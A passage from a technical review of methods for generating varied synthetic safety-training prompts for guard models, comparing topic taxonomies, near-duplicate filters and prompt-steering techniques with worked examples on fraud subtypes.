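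A better prompt for the list-writing model is unlikely to be enough to capture recent subtypes. The developer has to supply outside material, such as fraud warnings, incident reports or real user requests. Simula allows this because its model can work from a sample of existing data as well as a written description.

### Do finer topics make the output more varied?

Wang and colleagues compared their tree with repeated sampling from a plain instruction, using GPT-4o for both. They measured the average cosine similarity between items, so a lower number means more variety.

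| Type of data | Repeated sampling | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Code | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Psychology stories | 0.42 | 0.23 |

When two small models were trained on each kind of data, the data from the tree gave better results than the data from repeated sampling in nine of ten comparisons and the same result in the other.

This is good evidence that a tree produces more varied data than repeated sampling does. But average similarity, which Su and colleagues advise against using, can fall even if no new subtypes appear. The study also compares a full tree with no tree, so it doesn't show whether four levels are better than two. For code, a filter also removed similar items from the tree's output, which may explain part of that difference.

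Davidson and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of depth. They compared two versions of Simula that differed only in whether they drew on the top level of each tree or on every level. They tested both on cybersecurity questions, law exams, school mathematics and a general exam in several languages. In samples of 1,000 items, the deeper topics were crucial for increasing the average distance between items across the dataset.

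The researchers also measured coverage, by having a model assign each item to its closest topic in a tree. The full system reached more of the finer topics than the real datasets did. However, the test used the researchers' own generated trees. A method that generates items from a list of topics should score well on that kind of list, and missing a subtype that isn't in the tree wouldn't lower its score.

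Deeper topics alone also didn't reliably produce better training data. They gave no improvement over the top-level version on the law exams, and on school mathematics the results improved slightly more slowly as the dataset grew. Only combining deeper topics with more variety inside each topic raised performance on every dataset.

None of these datasets consists of unsafe requests. A generator rarely refuses to write an algebra problem, but it may refuse some fraud subtypes more often than others, which would leave too few prompts in those leaves. The experiments suggest that a deeper tree will spread the prompts out, but they can't show how many missing subtypes of fraud or weapons it would restore.

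### Topic structures in safety datasets

Safety developers have used anywhere from a handful of topics to several thousand. In *WILDGUARD*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) split four broad risk categories into 13 subcategories. The training set for their guard model includes 16,513 direct harmful requests from a structured generation pipeline, an average of about 1,270 per subcategory. They tested what each main component of the training data contributes and whether training one model on three tasks at once helps. Neither test shows whether a finer split, into 130 subcategories for example, would have worked better.

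*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes guard models built at IBM that recognise six specific risks, including violence and profanity, under a general category of harm. Fraud has no heading of its own and would probably count as unethical behaviour, which includes any action that violates moral or legal standards. People can apply such broad headings consistently. Three annotators labelled each sample, and their agreement score for unethical prompts was 0.89. But a developer couldn't use these labels to find out that a dataset lacks invoice fraud. The benchmark results don't isolate the effect of the choice of topics, because they compare Granite Guardian with guard models that also differ from it in many other ways.

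Kumar and colleagues report more than 1,500 topics for SAGE-RT. This number describes the plan, and the benefit of using so many topics is unknown because there is no version built from fewer topics for comparison.

### Evening out 2,255 entries

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, paid more attention to balance. They started from an existing bias-testing list of nearly 600 terms for groups of people. Over several rounds, they had GPT-4 write similar lists for seven other categories of risk. The combined list has eight categories, 71 divisions, 274 subdivisions and 2,255 entries at the finest level.

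GPT-3.5-turbo then wrote 128,766 questions. Each call supplied several entries from the list, some example questions and one of six styles of asking. To even out the totals, the program was more likely to choose entries that had fewer questions so far. Unlike independent calls, each call therefore took account of what earlier ones had produced. The process can also recover from failed calls, because an entry left with too few questions becomes more likely to be chosen again.

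The aim was an even spread over all the entries, but the published totals are uneven from one category to another.

| Category | Entries | Questions | Questions per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 562 | 18,391 | 33 |
| Crime | 409 | 15,502 | 38 |
| Privacy | 163 | 16,376 | 100 |
| Unethical conduct | 186 | 21,894 | 118 |
| All eight categories | 2,255 | 128,766 | 57 |

An entry under unethical conduct has more than three times as many questions as one under bias. The questions may still be spread evenly within each category, which is what matters for mode collapse there.

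Overlapping entries are a more serious weakness. The researchers noticed that GPT-4 was very good at listing similar concepts within a topic, but this also produced near-duplicates in their self-harm list. "Hopelessness" and "overwhelming feelings of hopelessness" are separate entries, as are "self-loathing" and "extreme self-loathing". Isolation from other people appears three times, in two subdivisions. With the same quota for each entry, it would get three times as many questions as a topic that appears once. The list also includes "chronic indecision", which hardly suggests any harmful request.

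A merging step like Simula's, which shows the critic a topic's neighbours, should catch the two entries on hopelessness. It could miss the repeated entries on isolation, because they are in different parts of the tree. To find those, a developer would have to compare every leaf with every other, for example by embedding a short description of each one and reading the closest pairs. The developer could also have the finished prompts labelled against the whole tree without revealing which leaf each came from. If half of the prompts written for one leaf are labelled as another, the two leaves probably need merging or clearer definitions.

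Zhang, Zhou and colleagues offer one comparison in support of their detailed list. They sorted all 148 self-harm test prompts from BeaverTails, an open safety dataset, into their own entries. Most of the prompts fell under a few entries, such as suicide, and almost none covered emotional harm. Their own dataset has about 10,000 questions on self-harm, spread evenly over the list.

The concentration in BeaverTails is evidence of a gap, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of finer topics. One set is nearly 70 times as large as the other. The self-harm list has about 90 entries, so 148 prompts drawn at random, with equal odds for every entry, would still leave about 17 empty. The comparison also uses the list that guided one of the two datasets. A fairer test would have the same generator write 10,000 questions from the word "self-harm" alone.

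The generated questions were also added to the pool of examples for later calls. That pool began with questions written by people, plus some written by GPT-4 for entries without a match. As the pool grew, the examples given to the generator included more and more of its own output. Because examples influence what a generator writes, this could have spread the same phrasing across many entries. Checking that the number of questions per entry was balanced wouldn't reveal this repetition.

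### HaloGuard's 2,940 subcategories

*HaloGuard 1.0* has the largest taxonomy of the five, with 46 policies, 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. But 17 of the policies, with 524 subcategories, describe ordinary harmless use, and some of the 2,416 subcategories under the harmful policies also describe legitimate uses. The one policy printed as an example, on violence, has 17 harmful subcategories and 15 legitimate ones. If the other harmful policies have a similar balance, the taxonomy has about 1,300 harmful subcategories, or 44 per harmful policy. This is still far more detailed than the 13 subcategories of Rao and colleagues.

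The paper justifies this design by claiming that a coarse instruction collapses to a few typical cases, but it reports no experiment that tests the claim. Such a test would compare prompts from the 29 policy names with prompts from the full list. The paper's main results are benchmark scores for the finished guard models. The smaller model's average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) is 90.9 on seven benchmarks, against 87.0 for the best competing model. But HaloGuard's developers also paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones, imitated the style of real text, translated much of the data into other languages, and used a different base model from most competitors. The fine taxonomy may have helped, but these scores can't show by how much.

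Even if this claim is wrong, the taxonomy is useful in practice because every prompt is labeled with its subcategory. A developer can count the prompts in each subcategory and trace a guard model's mistakes to a particular kind of misuse. The guard model doesn't have to learn thousands of subcategories, because they are merged into 75 broader labels for training, and an application needs only the final verdict of safe or unsafe.

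*HaloGuard 1.0* acknowledges that dividing categories this finely risks too few examples in some cells, inconsistent boundaries and wrong labels. To address inconsistent boundaries, its developers list the legitimate uses a classifier is most likely to confuse with each harmful subcategory. To address wrong labels, they limit the basic label to safe or unsafe and have a model check the records.

Their remedy for subcategories with too few examples is to set a target for each subcategory and upsample those that fall short. Upsampling normally means repeating existing records, which gives a rare subtype more weight in training but adds no new examples of it. Generating more prompts for the subcategory would be better where the generator can do it.

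The target also has to apply to the prompts left after filtering. When HaloGuard's prompts were translated, refusals typically removed 5% to 20% of the harmful ones in each language, and more in languages with little available text. If refusals are concentrated in certain subtypes, a tree that looked balanced before filtering can have nearly empty leaves afterwards.

### Repetition inside a leaf

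Prompts can also collapse within a leaf. The 50 prompts on invoice fraud might all involve the same message from the same sort of supplier. A developer could split invoice fraud again, but the splitting has to stop somewhere, and the generator's defaults still determine which cases appear within the smallest subtopics.

Davidson and colleagues describe the problem using the number of items, N, and the number of available topic combinations, V. If there are 200 combinations, a dataset of 100 items can include at most half of them, once each, while a dataset of 800 can include all of them four times each. As N/V grows, items written independently from the same combination become more alike.

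Simula therefore adds a step between the topic and the finished item. The model writes several short scenario descriptions in one call, and the system picks one at random. Because the model writes them together, it can make each one different. When N/V is very large, the model can instead write them one at a time, with its earlier attempts in context.

In the tests on examination questions and mathematics, this step increased the distance between each item and its nearest neighbours, even when the topics came only from the top level. The gains in variety from deeper topics and from scenario descriptions were generally additive, which makes sense if the tree spreads prompts across subtypes and the scenarios vary them within each subtype. Part of the gain may come from added complexity, since the same version of Simula also made half of the scenarios more complex. The full system needs up to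 five times as many model calls per item as the simplest version, not counting the calls that build the tree.

HaloGuard instead varies the form of the request. For example, it gives a subcategory of arson three ways of asking, three levels of detail and three formats, which makes 27 combinations. A subcategory with 50 prompts would average fewer than two per combination, so this finer division makes it more likely that some combinations have too few prompts. The combinations also don't specify the scenario. In a subcategory for invoice fraud, the generator could write about the same fake supplier in all 27 combinations, and the subcategory would look full while containing only one kind of invoice fraud.

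## What does rejecting near-duplicates achieve?

A near-duplicate filter rejects any new prompt that is too similar to one the developer has already kept. If 40 of the prompts on invoice fraud involve the same message from the same supplier, the filter can cut them down to one or two. It can't add the missing kinds of invoice fraud, because it only chooses among prompts the generator has written.

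### The basic filter

The filter applies one rule to each prompt in turn:

keep the new prompt if its highest similarity to any kept prompt is below the threshold

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) used this rule to build a dataset of 52,445 ordinary instructions. The researchers started with 175 tasks written by people and had GPT-3 write new ones, showing it eight examples at a time, six by people and two of its own. They added a new instruction to the pool only if its similarity to every existing instruction was below 0.7.

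*CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit for preparing training data that applies the same rule with a different similarity measure and a default threshold of 0.92. The measure largely determines which prompts the filter removes.

### Three ways to compare prompts

Take four harmless requests:

- A: "Please give me a simple recipe for lentil soup"
- B: "Please give me a simple recipe for apple cake"
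- C: "Please give me a quick recipe for lentil soup"
- D: "How do I cook soup from lentils?"

A developer would probably want to keep A and B, which ask for different dishes, and treat C and D as repeats of A.

*Self-Instruct* uses ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between:

ROUGE-L = 2 × length of the shared series / total words in both texts

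Another measure, Jaccard similarity, compares the two sets of short word sequences:

Jaccard similarity = sequences in both texts / different sequences in either text

The table gives both scores, using sequences of three words for the second.

| Pair | ROUGE-L | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (different dish) | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| A and C (one adjective changed) | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| A and D (same dish, new wording) | 0.13 | 0 |

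At the *Self-Instruct* threshold of 0.7, ROUGE-L rejects C, but it also rejects the apple cake and keeps D. Rao and colleagues filtered WildGuard's generated prompts by 3-gram overlap, with a threshold of 0.5. On these examples, that rule would reject the apple cake and keep both repeats of the lentil soup. It would keep C because changing a word in the middle breaks three of the seven 3-grams, while changing the last two words breaks only two.

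Comparing the full sets of sequences for every pair of prompts is slow on a large dataset, so Rao and colleagues used a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function assigns each sequence a number that looks random but is always the same for that sequence, and the program records only the smallest number for each prompt. The chance that two prompts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so the fraction of matches across, say, 128 hash functions is a good estimate of that similarity.

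The program can also avoid comparing most pairs. For example, it could divide the 128 numbers into 32 groups of four and compare two prompts only if all four numbers match in at least one group. A pair with a Jaccard similarity of 0.5 then has about an 87% chance of being compared, and a pair with a similarity of 0.2 about a 5% chance. *SEDD* (2025), a paper on faster duplicate removal, describes this combination as a standard approach. *Chain of Risk* (2026) applies it to unsafe prompts pooled from several datasets, so that lightly edited copies of one template don't outweigh everything else.

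Embeddings should do better on the recipes, since A, C and D mean nearly the same thing. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset of prompts for image generators, uses them for this reason. Generated prompts often share a sentence pattern but differ in an important detail, and the paper points out that word overlap may remove them anyway. Embeddings can have this problem too, since general ones also reflected the template in the test by Ding and colleagues.

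*SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) made embedding filters practical for very large collections. The method clusters the embeddings with k-means, compares items only within a cluster, and keeps one item from each group of duplicates. On web text, a strict threshold found templates in which only a name or a place had changed. A looser one also removed separately written advertisements for Nike shoes. NVIDIA offers the SemDeDup procedure in a current data-preparation tool.

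Whether a template with one changed name is a duplicate depends on the category. In the hate category, two topics may differ only in the name of the targeted group, so a filter that treats such prompts as copies could remove variety the developer wanted.

### Where to set the threshold

*GSM-SEM* (2026), which generates variants of mathematics problems, uses a cosine similarity threshold of 0.85 and describes it as a widely recognised cutoff. Other projects use different thresholds. The safety training dataset *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.7, *Fine-T2I* uses 0.8, and *CuratorKIT* defaults to 0.92. These three use the same embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, so a difference in models can't explain the range. They embed different kinds of text, which may justify some of the variation.

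The choice of similarity threshold can change the size of a dataset several times over. In a collection of 440 million images, Abbas and colleagues kept about 80% at a threshold of 0.999, half at 0.876 and 20% at 0.74. They chose the threshold by trying values on a tenth of the clusters until they got the dataset size they wanted. This is practical, but the resulting threshold doesn't mark the point at which two items become the same request.

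Narrow subjects may need a higher similarity threshold. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) notes that cybersecurity texts look similar by default because they share specialist terms. When the model's developers searched the training data for copies of test questions, they raised their threshold to 0.8 to avoid false matches and had a language model check some of the pairs. Fraud prompts also share a vocabulary, so a threshold that works across a whole safety dataset could be too low within the fraud category.

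A developer can calibrate the similarity threshold by measuring how similar human-written prompts are to one another. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which describes a Russian-language benchmark, calculates the 95th percentile of similarity between expert-written instructions for each type of task. For the basic filter, the percentile should be calculated from each prompt's similarity to its closest match rather than to every other prompt. If 5% of ordinary pairs exceed the threshold, a new prompt will be too similar to about 50 of 1,000 kept prompts, and the filter will reject almost everything.

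*CuraWeb* (2026), a paper on web text for pretraining, argues that any fixed similarity cutoff, such as 0.95, deletes too much near the boundary. For similarities between 0.90 and 1.00, it replaces automatic deletion with a weighted vote.

The filter also needs to compare the right text. For preference data, *CuratorKIT* embeds the preferred answer instead of the prompt. In safety training, the preferred answer to an unsafe request is often a refusal, and refusals tend to look alike. The filter could therefore treat two prompts about different frauds as duplicates because the assistant refused both in the same words.

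### Order and grouping

The result also depends on which prompt comes first. Suppose prompt B has a similarity of 0.87 to both A and C, while A and C have a similarity of 0.5 to each other. A filter with a threshold of 0.85 keeps A and C if it processes them in the order A, B, C, but keeps only B if it starts with B.

Abbas and colleagues tested three rules for choosing which duplicate to keep, and the accuracy of the image models they trained differed by only about 0.2 percentage points. But they still had around 176 million images after filtering. In a fraud category with nine prompts on market manipulation, losing two or three because of the order in which the filter processed them would matter more.

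A developer can choose the order deliberately. SSPBench Safety, a regularly updated test set from QCRI, a computing research institute in Qatar, scores candidate prompts for quality, difficulty and other properties. A selection program then picks from them while enforcing a minimum embedding distance between the chosen prompts, so high-scoring prompts can take precedence over ones that came first. If distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, a minimum distance of 0.15 is the same rule as a cosine similarity threshold of 0.85.

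Some projects compare prompts only within a category. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models adjust their help to a user's intent. It grouped prompts by kind of harm and type of task, then dropped prompts that had a ROUGE-L score above 0.7 with another prompt in the same group. Comparing within groups prevents a prompt in a large category from displacing a similar one in a small category. It also saves time, since 100,000 prompts form about 5 billion pairs, but only about 50 million if divided into 100 equal groups.

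However, a filter that works only within categories will miss a template that appears once in each. *Fine-T2I* avoids this by filtering within 128 groups and then running a second pass across them. *Primus* (2025), a cybersecurity training dataset, shows how much filtering only within groups can miss in web data. Its developers started from web text that others had already filtered separately for each crawl. When they filtered a high-scoring part of that text as a whole, it shrank from 1.21 billion tokens to 0.23 billion.

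### Pairs that differ in one word but in intent

A request to detect fake invoices and a request to produce them may differ only in the verb. If each is nine words long, their ROUGE-L score is 0.89, so a filter with a threshold of 0.7 would delete one of them. Embeddings may also place them close together, since they share a topic and nearly all their words.

These pairs are some of the most useful data for a guard model. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports 231,231 paired records in its source data, which teach the classifier that a word like "malware" isn't enough to make a request unsafe.

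A filter that ignores the labels could delete whichever prompt in such a pair it processes second. If it deleted the harmless prompts, the guard model might learn to block anything that mentions the topic. The developer can avoid this by comparing only prompts with the same label, or by keeping or rejecting each pair as a unit. HaloGuard's developers treat pairs as units when they divide data between training and testing.

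Deliberate paraphrases need similar protection from the filter. Uppaal and colleagues wanted to know if a model's behaviour changes when an ambiguous request is slightly reworded, so they generated four paraphrases of each prompt. They did this after removing duplicates, so the filter didn't delete the paraphrases.

### How much do filters remove from safety datasets?

Rejection rates vary widely. For *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues collected 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and kept 40,961, rejecting about 92%. They filtered first by shared word sequences, then by weighted word counts (threshold 0.6), and finally by embeddings (threshold 0.7).

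The 92% reflects more than generators repeating themselves. Five of the 18 sources drew on the same collection of test prompts from Anthropic, and one source drew on another, so the pool contained copies from the start. The filters also removed instructions that resembled questions in the test sets, because training on near-copies of the questions can inflate a model's score.

*SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), which describes guard models for Southeast Asia, cut its synthetic data by 13%, from 1 million to 870,000 examples per language. It removed examples that a simple classifier could label confidently from their words alone, ignoring word order, and didn't compare prompts with each other. In synthetic safety data, harmful examples are often phrased as commands and safe ones as questions, and a guard model can learn this pattern instead of learning to recognise harm. The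 method can delete a unique prompt if its words reveal the label, and keep two near-copies if their words don't, so the 13% isn't comparable with the 92% for *STAR-1*.

In work outside safety, Lingo and Chhajer calculated that a similarity threshold of 0.85 would reject only 3.0% of the ideas from plain prompting, even though the generator had rated most of them as fairly predictable. A low rejection rate may therefore mean only that the generator varies its ideas enough to stay under the threshold.

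### The mix can stay skewed

The next example filters 1,000 fraud prompts, split among the five subtypes from the earlier example according to the trained model's probabilities. The rejection rates are invented, and they favour the filter by assuming it rejects a larger share of prompts from the common subtypes.

| Subtype | Before | Rejected | After | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 582 | 60% | 233 | 46% |
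| Financial scams | 227 | 40% | 136 | 27% |
| Document forgery | 146 | 30% | 102 | 20% |
| Academic dishonesty | 36 | 20% | 29 | 6% |
| Market manipulation | 9 | 0% | 9 | 2% |

The filter has removed almost half of the prompts, and no near-duplicates remain at the chosen threshold. But the entropy-based effective number of subtypes rises only from 3.0 to 3.6, and nine prompts on market manipulation remain. If the filter had rejected the same share of every subtype, the mix wouldn't have changed. The mix can even get worse if the generator describes a common subtype in many ways but always uses the same wording for a rare one.

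*STAR-1* shows the same limitation at the level of categories. Some of its eight categories were still overrepresented among the 40,961 remaining instructions, so Wang, Tu and colleagues balanced them in a separate step. They first kept the 2,368 examples whose reasoning and answers received full marks from GPT-4o. Each example then received a discard score:

discard score = share of examples from its source × share in its category

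An example scored zero unless both shares were at least average. The example with the highest score was removed repeatedly until 1,000 examples remained. The resulting set was more balanced but still uneven, because some categories started with too few high-quality examples.

WildGuard's data is also uneven after filtering, although Rao and colleagues listed narrow topics by hand and gave them to GPT-4. Its training data has between 882 and 3,178 direct requests per subcategory. The filter may not have caused this unevenness, because Rao and colleagues also sampled from the prompts the filter kept.

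### The cost of waiting for a rare subtype

A developer could keep generating until the rare subtypes have enough prompts. If p is the probability that a draw belongs to the subtype, and u is the share of those draws that are usable and pass the filter, then:

expected draws = prompts needed / (p × u)

In the five-subtype example, market manipulation has a probability of about 0.9%. If every draw is usable, collecting 20 prompts on it takes about 2,200 draws on average, and a 95% chance of getting all 20 requires about 3,100. If the instruction names market manipulation, the probability is close to 1 and about 20 draws are enough. If the filter rejects half of the prompts on the subtype, the averages double to about 4,400 draws without naming it and 40 with naming it, so naming the subtype still reduces the number of draws by a factor of about 110.

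At 15 prompts per call, 2,200 draws take about 147 calls, which many developers could afford. They would also have to pick the 20 prompts out from the other 2,180. But getting 20 prompts of the rarer subtype from the same example, which has a probability of 1 in 275,000, would take about 5.5 million draws. No similarity threshold reduces that number, because the filter runs after each prompt's subject is set.

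Uppaal and colleagues started with a heavily skewed set of prompts from a public safety dataset, which had few examples of some combinations of harm and task. To fill these gaps directly, they had the generator write more topic summaries for those combinations by naming both the harm and the task in the instruction. In later rounds, they also showed it the summaries they had already accepted as examples to avoid. They could find the gaps by counting the examples in each cell of a grid of seven kinds of harm and six types of task. A near-duplicate filter has no such grid, so it can't detect an empty cell.

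## Can changes to the prompt make each new batch different?

A developer can rewrite the instruction before each call to list what the dataset already contains and what it lacks. In tests outside safety, the generator wrote fewer repeats with this method, whereas a near-duplicate filter only removes repeats afterwards. Simpler changes include asking for several candidates with probabilities, assigning a persona, and supplying a real user's message as an example of style. None of the tests described below measured coverage of subtypes within a harm category, so the claim that these changes improve it rests partly on inference.

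### A prompt that changes with the dataset

Dynamic Context Evolution, Lingo and Chhajer's steered method, has three parts. In one, the generator estimates the probability that another language model would produce the same idea, and a program discards any idea with an estimate of 0.10 or higher. For example, a smart water bottle gets 0.45 and is discarded, while a shipping container with walls of compressed farm waste gets 0.03 and is kept.

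The second part is a near-duplicate filter with a threshold of 0.85. The program stores the embeddings of accepted ideas and also uses this memory to write a new prompt for each batch, which includes:

- the ten most recently accepted ideas, as ideas to avoid
- five ideas from the most crowded regions of the embedding space, also to avoid
- the number of ideas in each category, so that the generator can see which are thin

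The prompt stays short because it summarises the dataset instead of listing all of it. Each prompt also contains one of four directions, which rotate from batch to batch. One lists the categories with the fewest ideas and requires at least half of the new ideas to come from them. Another lists assumptions behind recent ideas and tells the generator to reverse them. A third tells the generator to consider how someone from an unrelated industry would approach the task, and the fourth sets an extreme constraint, such as packaging that costs nothing to make. The first 40% of batches explore broadly, and the rest concentrate on gaps.

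For a fraud dataset, the generation prompt for batch 100 might include counts so far, such as 210 prompts on phishing and two on market manipulation. It could also prohibit another fake bank email and require three of the next five prompts to cover market manipulation, grant fraud or faked deaths.

### How much repetition did it prevent?

Lingo and Chhajer ran 200 batches of five ideas in each of three domains: sustainable packaging, exam questions for introductory biology and computer science, and creative writing prompts. They used GPT-5-mini for all three and repeated the packaging run with Claude Haiku 4.5.

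With plain prompting of GPT-5-mini, 8.4% of later writing prompts repeated earlier ones, compared with 4% for packaging and 34% for exam questions. The full method's rate was 0% in all three domains, but its duplicate filter guarantees this result.

The share of candidates rejected is more informative because it shows how often the generator still wrote something unusable. The next table compares the full method with a version that has both filters but uses the same prompt every time.

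| Run | Rejected with a fixed prompt | Rejected with a changing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging, GPT-5-mini | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| Writing prompts, GPT-5-mini | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Exam questions, GPT-5-mini | 15.5% | 8.1% |
| Packaging, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.1% | 11.0% |

The changing prompt helped most where the generator repeated itself most. This is the best evidence that giving a generator information about its earlier output changes what it writes. Each row compares single runs, so the small difference for packaging with GPT-5-mini could be chance. With that model, the full method cost about $0.50 to $0.60 per 1,000 candidates, which is unlikely to be an obstacle.

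### Which parts of the method help?

Lingo and Chhajer tested the three parts alone and in combination on packaging ideas to separate their effects. The late-repeat figures in the table are averages over three runs for plain prompting, the full method and the two filters together, and over two runs for the obviousness filter alone. The other late-repeat figures come from one run, as do all the cluster counts.

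| Version | Late repeats | Clusters after 200 batches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 5.6% | 2 |
| Obviousness filter | 3.2% | 14 |
| Duplicate filter | 0% | 9 |
| Obviousness and duplicate filters | 0% | 2 |
| Changing prompt | 2.8% | 17 |
| Changing prompt and duplicate filter | 0% | 19 |
| Full method | 0% | 18 |

All three versions with a changing prompt reached 17 to 19 clusters, while the duplicate filter alone reached 9. This is consistent with the filter only being able to select from the ideas already generated, while a changing prompt adds new ones. But plain prompting produced 2 to 17 clusters across its three runs, so two runs of the same method can differ by more than that. The higher counts in all three versions are more convincing together than any one of them compared with the filter.

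The obviousness filter seems to have done very little. Lingo and Chhajer found that its 0.10 limit would have rejected 852 of 1,000 ideas from plain prompting, but it rejected almost none from the full method. With the duplicate threshold loosened to 0.95, 999 of 1,000 candidates passed both filters, so the obviousness filter removed at most one. The full method's prompt asks the generator for ideas with a probability below 0.10, and the generator apparently responded by giving nearly all of its ideas a low probability.

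The instruction may still have led to less obvious ideas, but the ratings are poor evidence of this. Among the ideas from plain prompting, the correlation between an idea's rating and its distance from the centre of the set was only −0.065. A stricter limit of 0.05 did remove ideas, and the remaining 564 retained slightly more novelty. A developer could probably drop the obviousness filter without losing much, since the version without it had 19 clusters.

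The full method's advantage in retained novelty is also uncertain. On average, its last batch scored 23.6% as high as its first, compared with 20.4% for plain prompting, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. With only three pairs of runs, Lingo and Chhajer's test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.25, so it couldn't have detected even a large effect. The single run with only a duplicate filter scored higher than either, at 26.1%. A simpler alternative, pooling three plain runs and removing the duplicates, scored 21.6%.

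### Would it work for fraud prompts?

The direction that names thin categories targets missing subtypes most directly, but its acceptance rate of 90.8% was the lowest of the four. One reason may be that the generator made up its own category labels. It used 707 different labels for 950 packaging ideas, so by the end nearly every category looked thin and the direction gave little guidance.

A safety developer can avoid this by making the generator choose from a fixed list of subtypes. In a run of 200 batches, 50 would name thin subtypes, and at least three of the five prompts in each would have to cover them. If the generator complies, that makes at least 150 prompts, or seven or eight for each of the 20 leaves in the fraud tree. However, it is simpler for a developer with such a list to assign each leaf a quota from the start. The changing prompt would then be more useful within a leaf, where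 the list doesn't specify the scenarios.

The other three directions mainly vary the scenario, and they could lead the generator to write prompts outside the harm category. Reversing the assumption that packaging costs something still produces an idea about packaging, but reversing the assumption that a victim is unaware of the scheme could produce a request with no fraud in it. Such a prompt would score well on measures of novelty, so the developer needs to check that each prompt belongs to the category before adding it to the memory.

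Lingo and Chhajer stopped each run at 1,000 candidates, so their results don't show whether better feedback would delay or remove the plateau that Ma and colleagues found at about 3,000 items.

### A test with trained classifiers

Lingo and Chhajer also checked whether the more varied ideas made better training data. For each method, they trained a small classifier on 80% of the ideas to predict the category the generator had assigned to each one, then tested it on the other 20%. The table shows the results for exam questions, with each dataset limited to its largest categories.

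| Source of exam questions | Training examples | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 355 | 83.8% |
| Both filters, fixed prompt | 147 | 43.5% |
| Full method, duplicate threshold 0.85 | 54 | 12.7% |
| Full method, duplicate threshold 0.90 | 164 | 44.9% |

Loosening the duplicate threshold tripled the number of training examples and raised the score by 32 points. Lingo and Chhajer conclude that a lack of data had been limiting the score, and recommend a looser threshold for repetitive subjects when the data is meant for training a classifier.

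The shortage arose mainly because the steered questions were spread over many more labels, which left few examples of each. The filter mattered less, since it kept 919 of the 1,000 exam questions. Only 68 of those belonged to the largest categories, compared with 444 under plain prompting. A guard model could face the same shortage if its developer divided a fixed number of prompts among too many subtypes and trained it to tell them apart.

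The high score for plain prompting is also misleading. Lingo and Chhajer tested each classifier on ideas from the same source as its training data, so a repetitive source puts near-copies in both the training and test data, which makes the test easier. A fairer test would use the same independent set of questions for every classifier.

In the other two domains, the full method scored slightly higher than plain prompting with the same number of categories: 19.3% against 17.1% for packaging, and 14.2% against 13.2% for writing prompts. But the full method's test sets had only 38 and 23 ideas, so each idea accounted for roughly 3 to 4 points. Without the limit on categories, the full method doubled the packaging score from 15.2% to 30.5% but cut the writing score from 15.0% to 3.6%. These results don't show whether steering makes better training data.

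### Several candidates with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling to reduce repetition, which they attribute partly to typicality bias. The developer asks the model for several responses in one call, usually five, and a probability for each.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical answer to whatever request it receives. The most typical answer to "tell me a joke" is a stock joke, but for "give me five jokes with their probabilities" it is a range of jokes, which should resemble the mix the model learned in pretraining. They also found that developers can get more variety by asking only for responses with a probability below some limit and lowering that limit.

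They compared this with asking for one response per call and with asking for a plain list. The first three rows of the table give people's ratings of pairs of outputs, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The last row gives the average accuracy of small models on mathematics tests after training on generated questions.

| Task | One per call | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
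| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Mathematics training data | 30.6% | 34.3% | 36.1% |

For the mathematics test, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition questions with each method. Another model wrote the solutions, and Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on the questions and solutions. The small models averaged 32.8% without this training and scored lower after training on questions requested one at a time. Their average rose to 37.5% with the best version of Verbalized Sampling, in which repeated prompts in one conversation requested five more questions with probabilities.

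The basic pipeline for safety prompts already asks for a batch in each call, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns. In mathematics, asking for a list accounts for 3.7 of the 5.5 points gained, and adding probabilities accounts for the other 1.8. Adding probabilities did almost nothing for the variety people saw in jokes, but it helped more with poems and stories.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit when it compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. When the models could give up to 100 answers, adding probabilities to the request raised coverage from 92.4% to 93.8% for Llama 8B but lowered it from 92.8% to 87.2% for GPT-4o. This suggests that writing the answers in one list matters most, because the earlier answers are in the model's context and it can avoid repeating them.

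*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study closer to safety testing, compared Verbalized Sampling with separate calls. Both methods generated starting cases for tests of computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The comparison used four generators and six set sizes, from 5 to 50 cases per task.

Verbalized Sampling produced more varied wording than separate calls. Average Self-BLEU fell from 0.502 to 0.362, and average edit distance, which measures how much one text must change to become another, rose from 0.398 to 0.492.

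The entropy of the strategies in the cases rose from 0.93 to 1.36. If Jones and colleagues used natural logarithms, this is roughly equivalent to an increase from 2.5 to 3.9 equally common strategies. The gain varied greatly by generator. Entropy more than doubled for Claude 4.5 Opus, from 0.88 to 1.84, but did not increase for GPT-5 (1.03 without the method and 1.00 with it).

These results don't isolate the effect of the probabilities. The separate calls produced one case each, while Verbalized Sampling produced several at a time in a continuing conversation, where the generator had its earlier cases in context. Asking for a plain list without probabilities in the same kind of conversation might have worked as well.

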